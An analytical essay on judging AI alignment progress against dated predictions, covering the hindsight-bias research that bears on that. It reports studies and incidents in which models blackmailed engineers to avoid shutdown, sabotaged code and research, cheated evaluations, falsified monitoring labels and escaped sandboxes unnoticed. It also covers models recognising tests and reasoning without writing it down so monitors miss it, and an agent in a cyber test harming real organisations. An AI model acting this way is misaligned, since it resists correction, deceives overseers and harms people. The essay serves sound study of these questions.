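Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, left a clearer record. Developers first train a language model only to predict the next piece of text. Some researchers feared that a large enough model might become an agent with goals of its own at this stage. In early 2023, Hubinger and four co-authors argued in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that this was unlikely, and that training on prediction alone should produce a predictor, however large the model.

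Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, compares that argument with what happened. At the start of 2024, he had given a presentation with his odds that each of three routes to misalignment would be catastrophic:

- 5–10% for predictive training on its own
- 10–15% for later training that accidentally brings out a misaligned character from among the many that the model can imitate
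- 20–25% for large amounts of training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, which reward gathering money and influence

By November 2025, models had become much larger and were still predictors after the first stage of training, so he lowered the first figure to 1–5%.

The change is smaller than it may sound. The midpoint of Hubinger's range for predictive training fell from 7.5% to 3%, which means that the evidence favoured safety by about 2.6 to 1. Adding the three risks together, ignoring any overlap, gives a total that falls from 35–50% to 31–45%. This assumes the other two haven't changed, since Hubinger gives no new numbers for them. He writes that he never expected most of the trouble to come from predictive training, which is consistent with his old figures, where it had the lowest odds of the three.

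This makes the case a useful contrast with the dispute over Barnett's post. "That was never the hard part" can be an excuse made up afterwards, but Hubinger can support it with a paper from 2023 and odds from 2024. However, the odds come from his own later summary of the presentation, so the slides would be a better source. He is also judging his own prediction, and a model that hid its goals well might look just like a predictor.

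### Why the date matters

A dated prediction is better evidence than a remembered one because people can remember predictions they never made. Suppose 95% of people who predicted an outcome later remember predicting it, and 50% of people who didn't predict it also remember doing so. Someone who predicted the outcome is then only 1.9 times as likely to remember predicting it as someone who didn't. The 50% is a guess, but the students who made forecasts about Nixon's trips did misremember them as closer to what happened. A document written before the outcome doesn't have this problem unless somebody has edited it since.

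One defender of MIRI recalled a conversation with staff of an AI company in late 2021 or early 2022. The staff had suggested testing whether language models had trouble with ethical questions, and he had predicted that the models would find these no harder than other questions. He began the account with "if memory serves" and wasn't sure which company it was. Even if he remembered the prediction perfectly, GPT-3 had been out for more than a year by then. Another participant noticed this and suggested that he had already changed his mind by the time of the conversation. Checking the date of a prediction can therefore show that it came after much of the evidence.

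Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI in those years, wrote that by 2017 he had expected training on human ratings to work well for language models, but that his public writing didn't show this clearly. He also admitted that he had expected training on long tasks to matter much more by 2023 than it did. He could check that expectation against figures he had shared in autumn 2018, when he gave a 7.5% chance that training on short tasks alone would produce AI able to transform the economy by 2028. Readers can judge him by that forecast, but they have to take his word for what he expected of human ratings.

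Developers have begun to publish forecasts of their own safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 19 February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027, stated "moderate confidence" of success, and reported reaching the goal on 6 October 2026. The goal concerns misuse by people, not what a model pursues, and Anthropic assessed its own result. But because the company wrote down the test and the deadline first, anyone who now says the task was always trivial, or always hopeless, has to explain why Anthropic had only moderate confidence in February.

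### The problem list of 2016

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors, most of them at Google or OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It listed five problems that researchers could start working on immediately, and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. Amodei and his co-authors gave no odds or dates, so the list shows which problems they thought were worth studying, but not how hard they expected each one to be.

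**Negative side effects.** The robot might knock over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room. Three years later, Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov still used the broken vase to explain why rewards are easy to get wrong. Barnett has cited their post as typical of the time and asked why hardly anybody said that such problems would be trivial for an AI of human ability or less. At least one researcher, Abram Demski, had come close to saying this in 2018, when he called a method for protecting vases helpful for housecleaning robots but "not obviously helpful for aligning superintelligence."

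Language models in 2026 rarely need to be told that people don't want their vases broken, but they still take unwanted actions. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on things Claude did that the company hadn't intended, both in tests and in everyday use by its staff. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions attacks by AI systems on real people's computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. An AI that covers up what it did presumably knew that somebody would object, so ignorance of human wishes is a poor explanation for these cases.

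**Reward hacking.** A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. Models still find such shortcuts in training, and the consequences are wider than the example suggests. Hubinger reports that models which learned to cheat this way also misbehaved badly in other situations. A partial remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable there, which makes it less likely to learn that it is the kind of system that cheats.

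In 2016, **scalable oversight** mainly meant supervising a system when people don't have time to check everything it does. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask the owner about every object. Developers have dealt with much of this by training a second model on a sample of human ratings and using it to rate the rest. Hubinger now uses the term for overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers. By his account, nobody had really met that problem by late 2025, because people could still understand what a model had done by reading the record of its work. Whether scalable oversight is largely solved or has barely begun may therefore depend on which problem the term refers to.

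**Safe exploration.** The robot should try out ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Developers mostly avoid this problem by training and testing models in closed-off computer environments, where mistakes should do no harm. This works only while the environments stay closed. Lindsey lists an incident during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute among the cases that Anthropic has had to investigate.

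**Distributional shift.** Habits that are safe in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. Current models cope with far more varied situations than 2016 models did. But they can also recognise some tests, which makes it harder to know whether their good behaviour will continue outside them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated and didn't say so.

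None of the five problems is solved. The robot versions are mostly easier than a reader in 2016 might have feared, but each has a counterpart in 2026 that the robot doesn't illustrate well. People will cite the robot to show that alignment is easy and the counterparts to show that it is hard.

### Explaining how a network works

Some problems have turned out to be harder than researchers hoped. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from the numbers inside a neural network, how it produces its answers. In a 2021 paper, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They presented it as a hope, writing that it could help to explain current safety problems and anticipate future ones "if this were possible."

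Four years later, Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, wrote that when a model summarises a document "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level," why it chooses one word over another. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more directly useful work. A year after that, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main aim had been "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". The team now prefers work that could improve safety within 18 months.

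A change of priorities doesn't prove that the old goal was too hard. Lindsey's stated reasons include the recent incidents and newer models doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, and both would be good reasons to switch even if the old programme had been going well. But Lindsey also writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. In the translation method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed, one model describes the internal state of the model being studied, a second tries to rebuild that state from the description, and the two are trained together until the rebuilt state is close to the original.

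Other researchers have revised their views in the opposite direction. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that networks are far easier to read than the field had believed. Most researchers had thought that a network packs unrelated ideas into the same neuron when it runs out of room. The famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata helped find some of the early evidence for this view, but now thinks that evidence was misread. When he retrained the image model with ordinary improvements to its design, the share of easily interpreted neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%.

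For language models, Cammarata can compare his new estimate with published ones. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job. Both estimates are figures, so the comparison doesn't rest on anyone's memory of how hopeless things once looked. But the model, the tools and the definition of "interpretable" all changed between the two estimates, and Cammarata says the number depends on where one sets the threshold.

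Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic (one in its fellowship programme), reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They used single neurons to detect harmful text, which worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) praises this line of work but points out that nobody outside the companies can tell whether it applies to their unpublished designs.

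Lindsey and Cammarata can both be right, because someone may know what each neuron responds to and still be unable to explain what the network does as a whole. The whole network has been harder to explain than researchers hoped in 2021, even though its parts seem easier to interpret than they thought in 2023.

### Who chooses the quotations

Dated texts protect against faulty memory, but people still have to choose which ones to quote. If an author has published 200 passages on a subject and worded ten of them carelessly, a critic can quote only those ten and misrepresent the other 190, while a defender can leave the ten out. In the dispute over Barnett's post, he and his opponents picked most of the passages to support a case. Barnett also chose whose record to examine. There would have been less to argue about if he had started with Christiano, who says he wrote repeatedly that AI would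 know what people disapprove of long before it became dangerous.

A fairer search would fix the authors, years and search terms in advance and collect every passage that matches. Someone who doesn't know which side each passage helps could then sort them into "won't understand", "won't care" and "hard to specify". Until somebody does this, the sample in the table below has the same weakness.

| Claim | Date | Author | What happened | Is the text enough to settle the dispute? |
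|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI may understand our values and not act on them | 2013–2016 | Bensinger, Bostrom, Soares | Models understand everyday values well, but this doesn't test whether a far more capable AI would act on them | Yes, that they gave the warning; no, whether it is right |
| Extracting human preferences safely will be hard | 2016 | Soares | Models answer everyday moral questions about as well as people | Partly, because the two sides disagree about what he meant by the task |
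| World control is only modestly harder than understanding English | 2010 | A commenter, with Yudkowsky's approval | Models understood English well by 2023 | Partly, because "modestly" could mean decades |
| Training on prediction alone is unlikely to produce an agent with goals | 2023 | Hubinger and co-authors | Larger models have remained predictors, and Hubinger's odds of catastrophe fell from 5–10% to 1–5% | Yes, that they expected it |
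| Five safety problems deserve work now | 2016 | Amodei, Olah and co-authors | Progress on all five, with new versions of each still open | No, because they didn't estimate difficulty |
| Reverse-engineering could make models explainable | 2021 | Elhage and colleagues | Single neurons look clearer than expected, but a full account has proven difficult | No, because they expressed a hope and not a forecast |

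## What alignment progress shows about the problems that remain

The dated texts record what people warned of, but informed people still disagree widely about how much the successes since then reveal about the problems still open. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Yudkowsky, replying to Hubinger's essay of November 2025, wrote that Anthropic was no more than a millionth of the way to giving Claude humane preferences.

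### Olah's difficulty scale

Several people in this dispute use a scale that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted on Twitter. It marks five points on a line for how hard alignment might be: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs. NP, and impossible. P vs. NP is the question, open since 1971, of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Olah also drew curves along the line to show how likely different groups think each level of difficulty is.

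In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger places alignment at "trivial" or "steam engine" on the scale if it only means training away bad behaviour that people can easily detect. He thinks alignment could still be as hard as Apollo, and that the evidence so far does little to rule this out.

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about alignment on the forum where Hubinger published, tried to work out how much labour the marks stand for. With the help of language models he reached these rough totals:

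| Project | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P vs. NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

By this count P vs. NP has taken less work than steam engine safety, yet Olah put it two marks further along the scale. It therefore mixes two kinds of difficulty. Apollo was hard mainly because it took so much effort, while P vs. NP is hard because nobody knows what sort of effort would succeed, so a government couldn't solve it just by hiring 400,000 people.

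The scale also leaves out how many tries people get. One critic of Hubinger's essay cites Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes in 1769 and allegedly drove it into a wall. Later builders could add brakes, but if the first crash had killed everyone, a problem only as hard as the steam engine would have been fatal.

The scale doesn't fully capture Soares's pessimism either. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he writes that a big reason for it is that almost nobody works on the parts of the problem he considers central. He calls it "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because he finds the technical problem extraordinarily difficult. So two people may place the problem at the same point on the scale and still differ about how much danger there is.

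### Four views of the same progress

Adrià Garriga-Alonso is the most hopeful of the four. He left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks alignment is much easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. In his view, new models cost too much and improve too gradually for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage. He argues that each aligned model can also help supervise the next, which is only slightly more capable by the end of training and less capable for most of it. And he thinks a model trained on a vast amount of human writing already has a detailed concept of goodness, so further training only has to bring it out.

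Dearnaley has also become less worried, and guesses that 10–20% of the work is done. Nuclear and air safety improved as people added layers of precautions and fixed the gaps between them, and he expects alignment to progress the same way. If he is right, today's work contributes to solving alignment, even though no single discovery will solve it.

He also doubts that a motive stops working once a mind is clever enough to understand where it came from. He knows that evolved hormonal responses make him care about his wife and child. He suspects he could have resisted them, but he never wanted to. But he doesn't expect the field to finish in time at its present rate, and wants it to grow more than twice as fast.

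Hubinger agrees that current models are fairly well aligned, but he worries that developers have met only the easy versions of the problems. The misaligned characters found in models so far wrote out their bad reasoning openly and treated invented scenarios as real, so people could find them and train them away. He expects more capable models to hide misalignment better.

He still worries most about training on long real-world tasks, the route he considered most likely in 2024. Such training could produce a system with long-term goals of its own, and that system would have a reason to behave well until training ended. Once it behaves well for that reason, training that rewards only results no longer corrects its goals. Developers had done little such training when he wrote.

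Yudkowsky and Soares think success with present systems is a poor guide to superhuman ones. In 2022 Soares described a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment fails to keep up. This could happen with a system that pursues people's approval rather than their good. It would act like a system that pursues their good for as long as helping people was the best way to win approval. Once it could win approval more easily by deceiving people, it would do that instead, and people could not have told from years of good behaviour which system they had.

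In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes how much this matters. Responding to a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If so, developers don't have to give an AI the right preferences about every imaginable future, but they do have to know that its good behaviour will carry over from the situations they tested to the ones it will meet.

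### Whether good behaviour carries over

The best evidence that it can comes from an attempt to stop one kind of misbehavior. In 2025 Anthropic showed that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop Claude Sonnet 4 from doing such things. The model misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged across three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

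The model was first trained on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, and in all of them the assistant resisted temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%.

They then tried conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. These conversations were much less like the tests, but training on them produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens (fragments of words) instead of about 85 million. The model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and this mattered a great deal. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

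The released models show the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have ranked the two models wrongly.

These results favour Garriga-Alonso and Dearnaley's view, because a small amount of the right training improved behaviour in quite different situations. But every test counted misbehaviour that a person can recognise, so the study shows improvements carrying over only between situations that people can check. It is much weaker evidence about work that nobody can check, which is where Hubinger expects problems.

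Seven months later Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account by Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the obvious training generalized poorly and tried several worse methods before reaching their best one. They measured that method's effects on older models in particular tests, while Lindsey was summing up broader experience. An optimist who cites only the 1%, or a sceptic who cites only Lindsey's sentence, omits much of what Anthropic's researchers reported in 2026.

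AI systems can now find such remedies themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave ten known failures, including deception and flattery, to automated researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8. The best methods significantly reduced each failure. These methods also worked on a test the automated researchers hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the automated researchers had trained. Twenty-eight experienced people, with up to eight hours each, did worse than the automated researchers.

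This supports the hope that each generation of AI can help align the next. However, Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public tests for them exist, so their sample contains only checkable problems. They contrast these with tasks such as scalable oversight, where flawed human judgment could let errors pass. Overseers may also still be able to follow a model that is 4.7 times larger.

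Developers haven't fully solved the checkable problems either. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of frontier models from several companies sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. Any description of models as "fairly well aligned" has to allow for such behaviour, although these findings don't mean that every model cheats or that any model usually does.

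Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its newest models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because its tests of the new ones found none. It acknowledges that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The two arguments are also less independent than they look, because misalignment that was hidden well enough would go unnoticed both in the earlier models and in tests of the new ones.

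### Whether anyone would notice a failure

In late 2025, Hubinger predicted in writing that misaligned models would get better at hiding. Garriga-Alonso replied that they would probably "act badly in ways we can verify", because models learn bad characters from human writing and those characters are no cleverer than people. Evidence from the following year is relevant to both predictions.

Models now often recognise when they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. Smith and his colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that the model had become much better at spotting tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed the model's internal signal for "this is a test", the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

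The newest models are even more suspicious that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure covers only tests, so interpreting it requires knowing how often the model has the same suspicion during ordinary work. If the rate there is 90%, the suspicion hardly helps the model distinguish tests from ordinary work, and its behaviour in tests may be quite representative. If the rate is only 5%, the model could behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.

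A model may also suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal state to look for cases where the suspicion made a difference. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour.

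In the summer of 2026, a model's suspicion that it was being tested accompanied harm to real people, though one would expect such a suspicion to improve its behaviour. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

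Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. This is a problem for the argument that models behave well because they understand human values, since the model could state the harm and attacked anyway. The setting was unusual, though, because hacking was the assigned task.

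AISI caught that incident by reading what the model had written and done, but this method is becoming less reliable. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技 on the Chinese news site ifeng, cites AISI figures showing that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had at best solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can miss whatever the model works out without writing.

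AISI also asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version without safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

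*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) compares such results with AISI's May paper on how oversight was likely to erode. It finds that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated." Readers can check the May paper to see what AISI expected.

Failures can go unnoticed even when a model makes no effort to hide them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. It missed the transcripts of the fourth, which happened in January and was discovered in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four and no others as serious.

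That last scan is somewhat reassuring, because if it caught only half of such incidents, it would have had about a 6% chance of finding all four known ones. But Anthropic knew about those four when it designed the scan, and finding them doesn't show how well the scan would work against a model that was trying to hide.

Both forecasts from 2025 have the same weakness. Hubinger says that the misalignment found so far was easy to detect, and Garriga-Alonso expects that to continue. But the record includes only failures that somebody detected, so it would look the same if there were others. The results on test awareness and unwritten reasoning don't show that models are hiding anything serious, but they do favour Hubinger's expectation that checking would get harder. His prediction was fairly safe, though, because the results for Sonnet 4.5 were already available when he wrote.

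### Whether there will be repeated tries

So far developers have been able to try again when something went wrong, and they have done so. Anthropic found the blackmail problem in its Claude 4 models, changed its training and reports better alignment in its models since Opus 4.5. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It resumed most of the paused tests about two months after disclosing the incident (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Garriga-Alonso says alignment will proceed through this kind of repeated correction. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, likewise told Transformer that safeguards can develop step by step with the models, but said this is still alignment "on easy mode"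 because the models aren't really superhuman.

Hubinger accepts that a single new model is unlikely to take over the world. He fears a slower failure, in which developers use a misaligned model for safety research and it secretly aligns its successor to itself instead of to them. It might only need to reverse the results of a few experiments, leaving little reasoning for a monitor to read. The developers would then keep making new attempts without learning from them.

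In UK AISI's sabotage tests, Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and was more likely to produce output that didn't match its written reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. This is some evidence that these tendencies don't simply grow with each release, but the institute warns that it tested few scenarios and that the models may have recognised them as tests.

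Garriga-Alonso replies that each model can check the next and that the steps between models are small. Hubinger answers that AI is improving exponentially, so the steps are growing. Another participant objects that this depends on the unit. The length of the tasks a model can finish grows exponentially, while scores on some combined measures of ability rise linearly. The argument depends on how much worse a model gets at spotting bad work as the model it checks becomes more capable relative to it, and neither unit measures that.

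Garriga-Alonso points to experiments in which non-experts, helped by an AI, successfully supervised a more knowledgeable AI. A critic replied that people and AI systems are currently good at different things, so combining them helps. If AI becomes better at everything, that benefit may disappear.

Small risks at each step can add up. If each hand-over from one model to the next had a 98% chance of going well, ten in a row would all go well about 82% of the time. At 90% each, the figure would be about 35%. Garriga-Alonso could answer that people will repair a hand-over that goes wrong, but they can only do so if they notice the problem.

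### Hindsight in each argument

*Teaching Claude Why* shows that explaining the reasons for good behaviour works better than only demonstrating it. Because this lesson sounds obvious in hindsight, readers may underestimate how hard the problem was. The order of the experiments is better evidence of its difficulty. Kutasov and colleagues first tried what most people would have tried, and it reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

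Garriga-Alonso's argument has a similar weakness. He recalls that training a model with written principles "sounded crazy" to him at first, and now says that it must work because human writing gives models such a large and clear concept of goodness. He may be right, but explanations that make a past success seem inevitable tend to strengthen hindsight bias. He could test his explanation by predicting which values will be easy to train and which won't.

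He also counts it against the pessimists that AI didn't surpass human intelligence in minutes. That is evidence about the speed of AI progress, which affects how many tries people get, but it is weak evidence about whether a method that works today will work on a superhuman system.

Sceptics can't fairly dismiss every success as something they always expected. Soares wrote about the sharp left turn in posts from 2022, before ChatGPT, so he didn't invent it to explain away later progress. But his prediction is about systems more capable than today's, and unless he says how much more capable, no amount of success would count against it.

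Hubinger's phrase "the easy version" has a related problem. People solve the problems whose results they can check, so almost any solved problem will look like the easy version afterwards. He reduces this risk by describing the hard versions in advance. If developers spend years training models on long real-world tasks and find no sign of power-seeking, even with tools that read the models' internal states, he will have to lower his estimate.

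Yudkowsky took his "one millionth" from a story about BACON, an early program that looked for numerical patterns in data. Its co-creator Herbert Simon suggested that a five-hour run might be worth up to one scientist's lifetime of work, and the writer Douglas Hofstadter put it at no more than a millionth of that. Yudkowsky thinks Hofstadter turned out to be right, but he chose the example knowing the outcome. Someone who chose Hardy's forecast about the prime number theorem instead could draw the opposite lesson, that experts overestimate how hard the remaining work is. Nobody can check Yudkowsky's figure, which expresses how far away he thinks the goal is.

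Dearnaley measured progress against a list of reasons for pessimism that Yudkowsky had published in mid-2022. This is a strength, since neither man could choose the items to suit later results. His estimate that the work is "10–20% done" is much weaker. By his own count, sometime between 1945 and 1954 rocket engineers had put in as much work as alignment researchers have, and that was less than 1% of the work that led to the Moon landings. An engineer in 1954 who thought the work was 10% done would have overestimated progress by a factor of more than ten.

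Dearnaley thinks alignment is further along than rocketry was, partly because investors are betting heavily that companies can build and control very capable AI. Those investors are probably judging future profits more than alignment.

### The calculation for an optimist and a sceptic

The disagreement is clearer with numbers, though the probabilities below are only illustrative. The claim is that present methods, improved step by step, will be enough to align superhuman AI. The observation is that today's models mostly do what people intend, with some serious lapses.

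Optimists and sceptics can agree that if the claim is true, the chance of seeing models behave this well by now was about 90%. They disagree about how likely this was if the claim is false. An optimist says 30%, because a problem that hard should have caused far more trouble already, while a sceptic says 80%, because the trouble starts only when models become more capable than their overseers.

| | Optimist | Sceptic |
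|---|---|---|
| Chance of today's behaviour if present methods will be enough | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of today's behaviour if they won't | 30% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.1 |
| Belief that present methods will be enough, starting from 50% | 75% | 53% |
| The same belief, starting from 60% (optimist) or 10% (sceptic) | 82% | 11% |

When both start from 50%, the whole difference comes from the second row. They should argue about that number because it depends on how closely the solved problems resemble the unsolved ones.

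If they also start from different beliefs, progress explains much less of the gap. The optimist's final odds are 36 times the sceptic's. Their starting odds already differed by a factor of 13.5, and their different readings of the evidence multiply that by only 2.7. If the sceptic accepted the optimist's 30%, the sceptic's belief would rise from 11% to 25%, and the two would still be far apart.

The second row is the most vulnerable to hindsight, since both people already know how today's models turned out. What people wrote beforehand doesn't fully support either figure. Soares and Hubinger had written that the worst trouble would come later, which supports a high figure. But the texts Barnett collected show that people also expected trouble with specifying human values, so a sceptic who now says 80% may be remembering more confidence than there was. A figure between 50% and 70% seems easier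 to defend, and would raise a 50% belief in present methods to between 56% and 64%.

Test awareness should make the optimist less confident. Suppose all the evidence of good behaviour comes from tests, and a model that would otherwise fail has a 50% chance of recognising them and passing anyway. The chance of good results then rises from 90% to 95% if present methods will be enough, and from 30% to 65% if they won't. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5, so the optimist ends up 59% confident that present methods will be enough, instead of 75%. Good behaviour in everyday use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test, would restore some of that confidence.

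On the optimist's numbers, bad behaviour by models would have been evidence of 7 to 1 against present methods (70% against 10%), compared with only 2 to 1 on the sceptic's. Someone who treats good results as strong support therefore has to take incidents like the one at AISI more seriously than a sceptic does.

By the same arithmetic, Dalrymple's change from about 45% to about 6.5% cuts the odds of extinction by a factor of nearly 12. His estimate covers more than alignment, and he may have had several separate reasons for changing it. But if the behaviour of current models were his only reason, he would have to think that behaviour about 12 times as likely in a world that survives as in one that doesn't. That is four times the ratio that even this optimist uses.

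## Recording difficulty estimates before the results are known

The optimist and the sceptic disagree most about how likely today's good behaviour was, assuming present methods won't be enough. Neither wrote down an estimate of that probability a few years ago, but people can still write down such estimates for experiments that nobody has run yet.

Recording a difficulty estimate in advance is better than correcting a later one for hindsight bias, because the bias varies too much for anyone to know how much to correct. But the record only shows how hard someone expected the problem to be, and that expectation may have been badly wrong.

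### Results that seem obvious once known

In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed *The American Soldier*, which drew on some 600,000 interviews with US troops in the Second World War. He listed a few supposed findings, each with a plausible explanation: better-educated men had shown more psychoneurotic symptoms because intellectuals are less stable than the man in the street; men from the countryside had been in better spirits than men from cities because they were used to hardship; and southerners had coped better than northerners with the heat of the South Sea islands.

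None of this was true. *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, in Behavioral Scientist, recounts that the researchers had found the opposite about education and the countryside, and that southerners had coped no better with the heat. Lazarsfeld remarked that readers would have called the real findings obvious too, and wrote, "Obviously something is wrong with the entire argument of 'obviousness.'" He didn't count how many readers he fooled. But if a result and its opposite would seem equally obvious, that sense of obviousness has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't help anyone tell which is true.

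Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, tested this with experiments. They had in mind observers who call a study's results so predictable that nobody needed to run it. Participants read how an experiment worked, then some read its result while others imagined that it had come out that way. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, summarise the findings. People who knew the result found it less surprising and thought a repeat of the experiment more likely to give the same result. Asking them to explain how the opposite could have happened reduced the bias but didn't remove it. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* repeated one of these experiments with 608 people and found an average effect of d = 0.40, almost the same as the average across the 95 studies that Guilbault and colleagues reviewed.

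Munnich and colleagues found much less bias in their own two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. In the first, people who hadn't seen the results gave the highest average ratings of surprise for all four studies, but the difference was statistically significant for only one, on television and language delay in children. The second showed no reliable differences in surprise. Before rating anything, everybody had to explain how a different result could have come about, and the researchers suspect this removed the bias. The differences may also have been smaller because people who didn't know a result had to start by explaining why it might occur, which could have made it seem more likely to them too.

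### Preregistration and how expected results seem

Many scientists already preregister their hypotheses and analysis plans, partly because they believe it protects them from hindsight bias about their own results. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, asked 351 people who presented posters at conferences how expected their results had been. Presenters who had preregistered gave much the same answers as those who hadn't (r = −.01). Given the sample size, the true correlation is probably between −0.11 and 0.09, so preregistration was at most weakly related to how expected the results seemed.

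The researchers were surprised too. In a passage that Rubin quotes in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, they conclude that psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. They may be right, and the weak results of Munnich and colleagues would be consistent with this.

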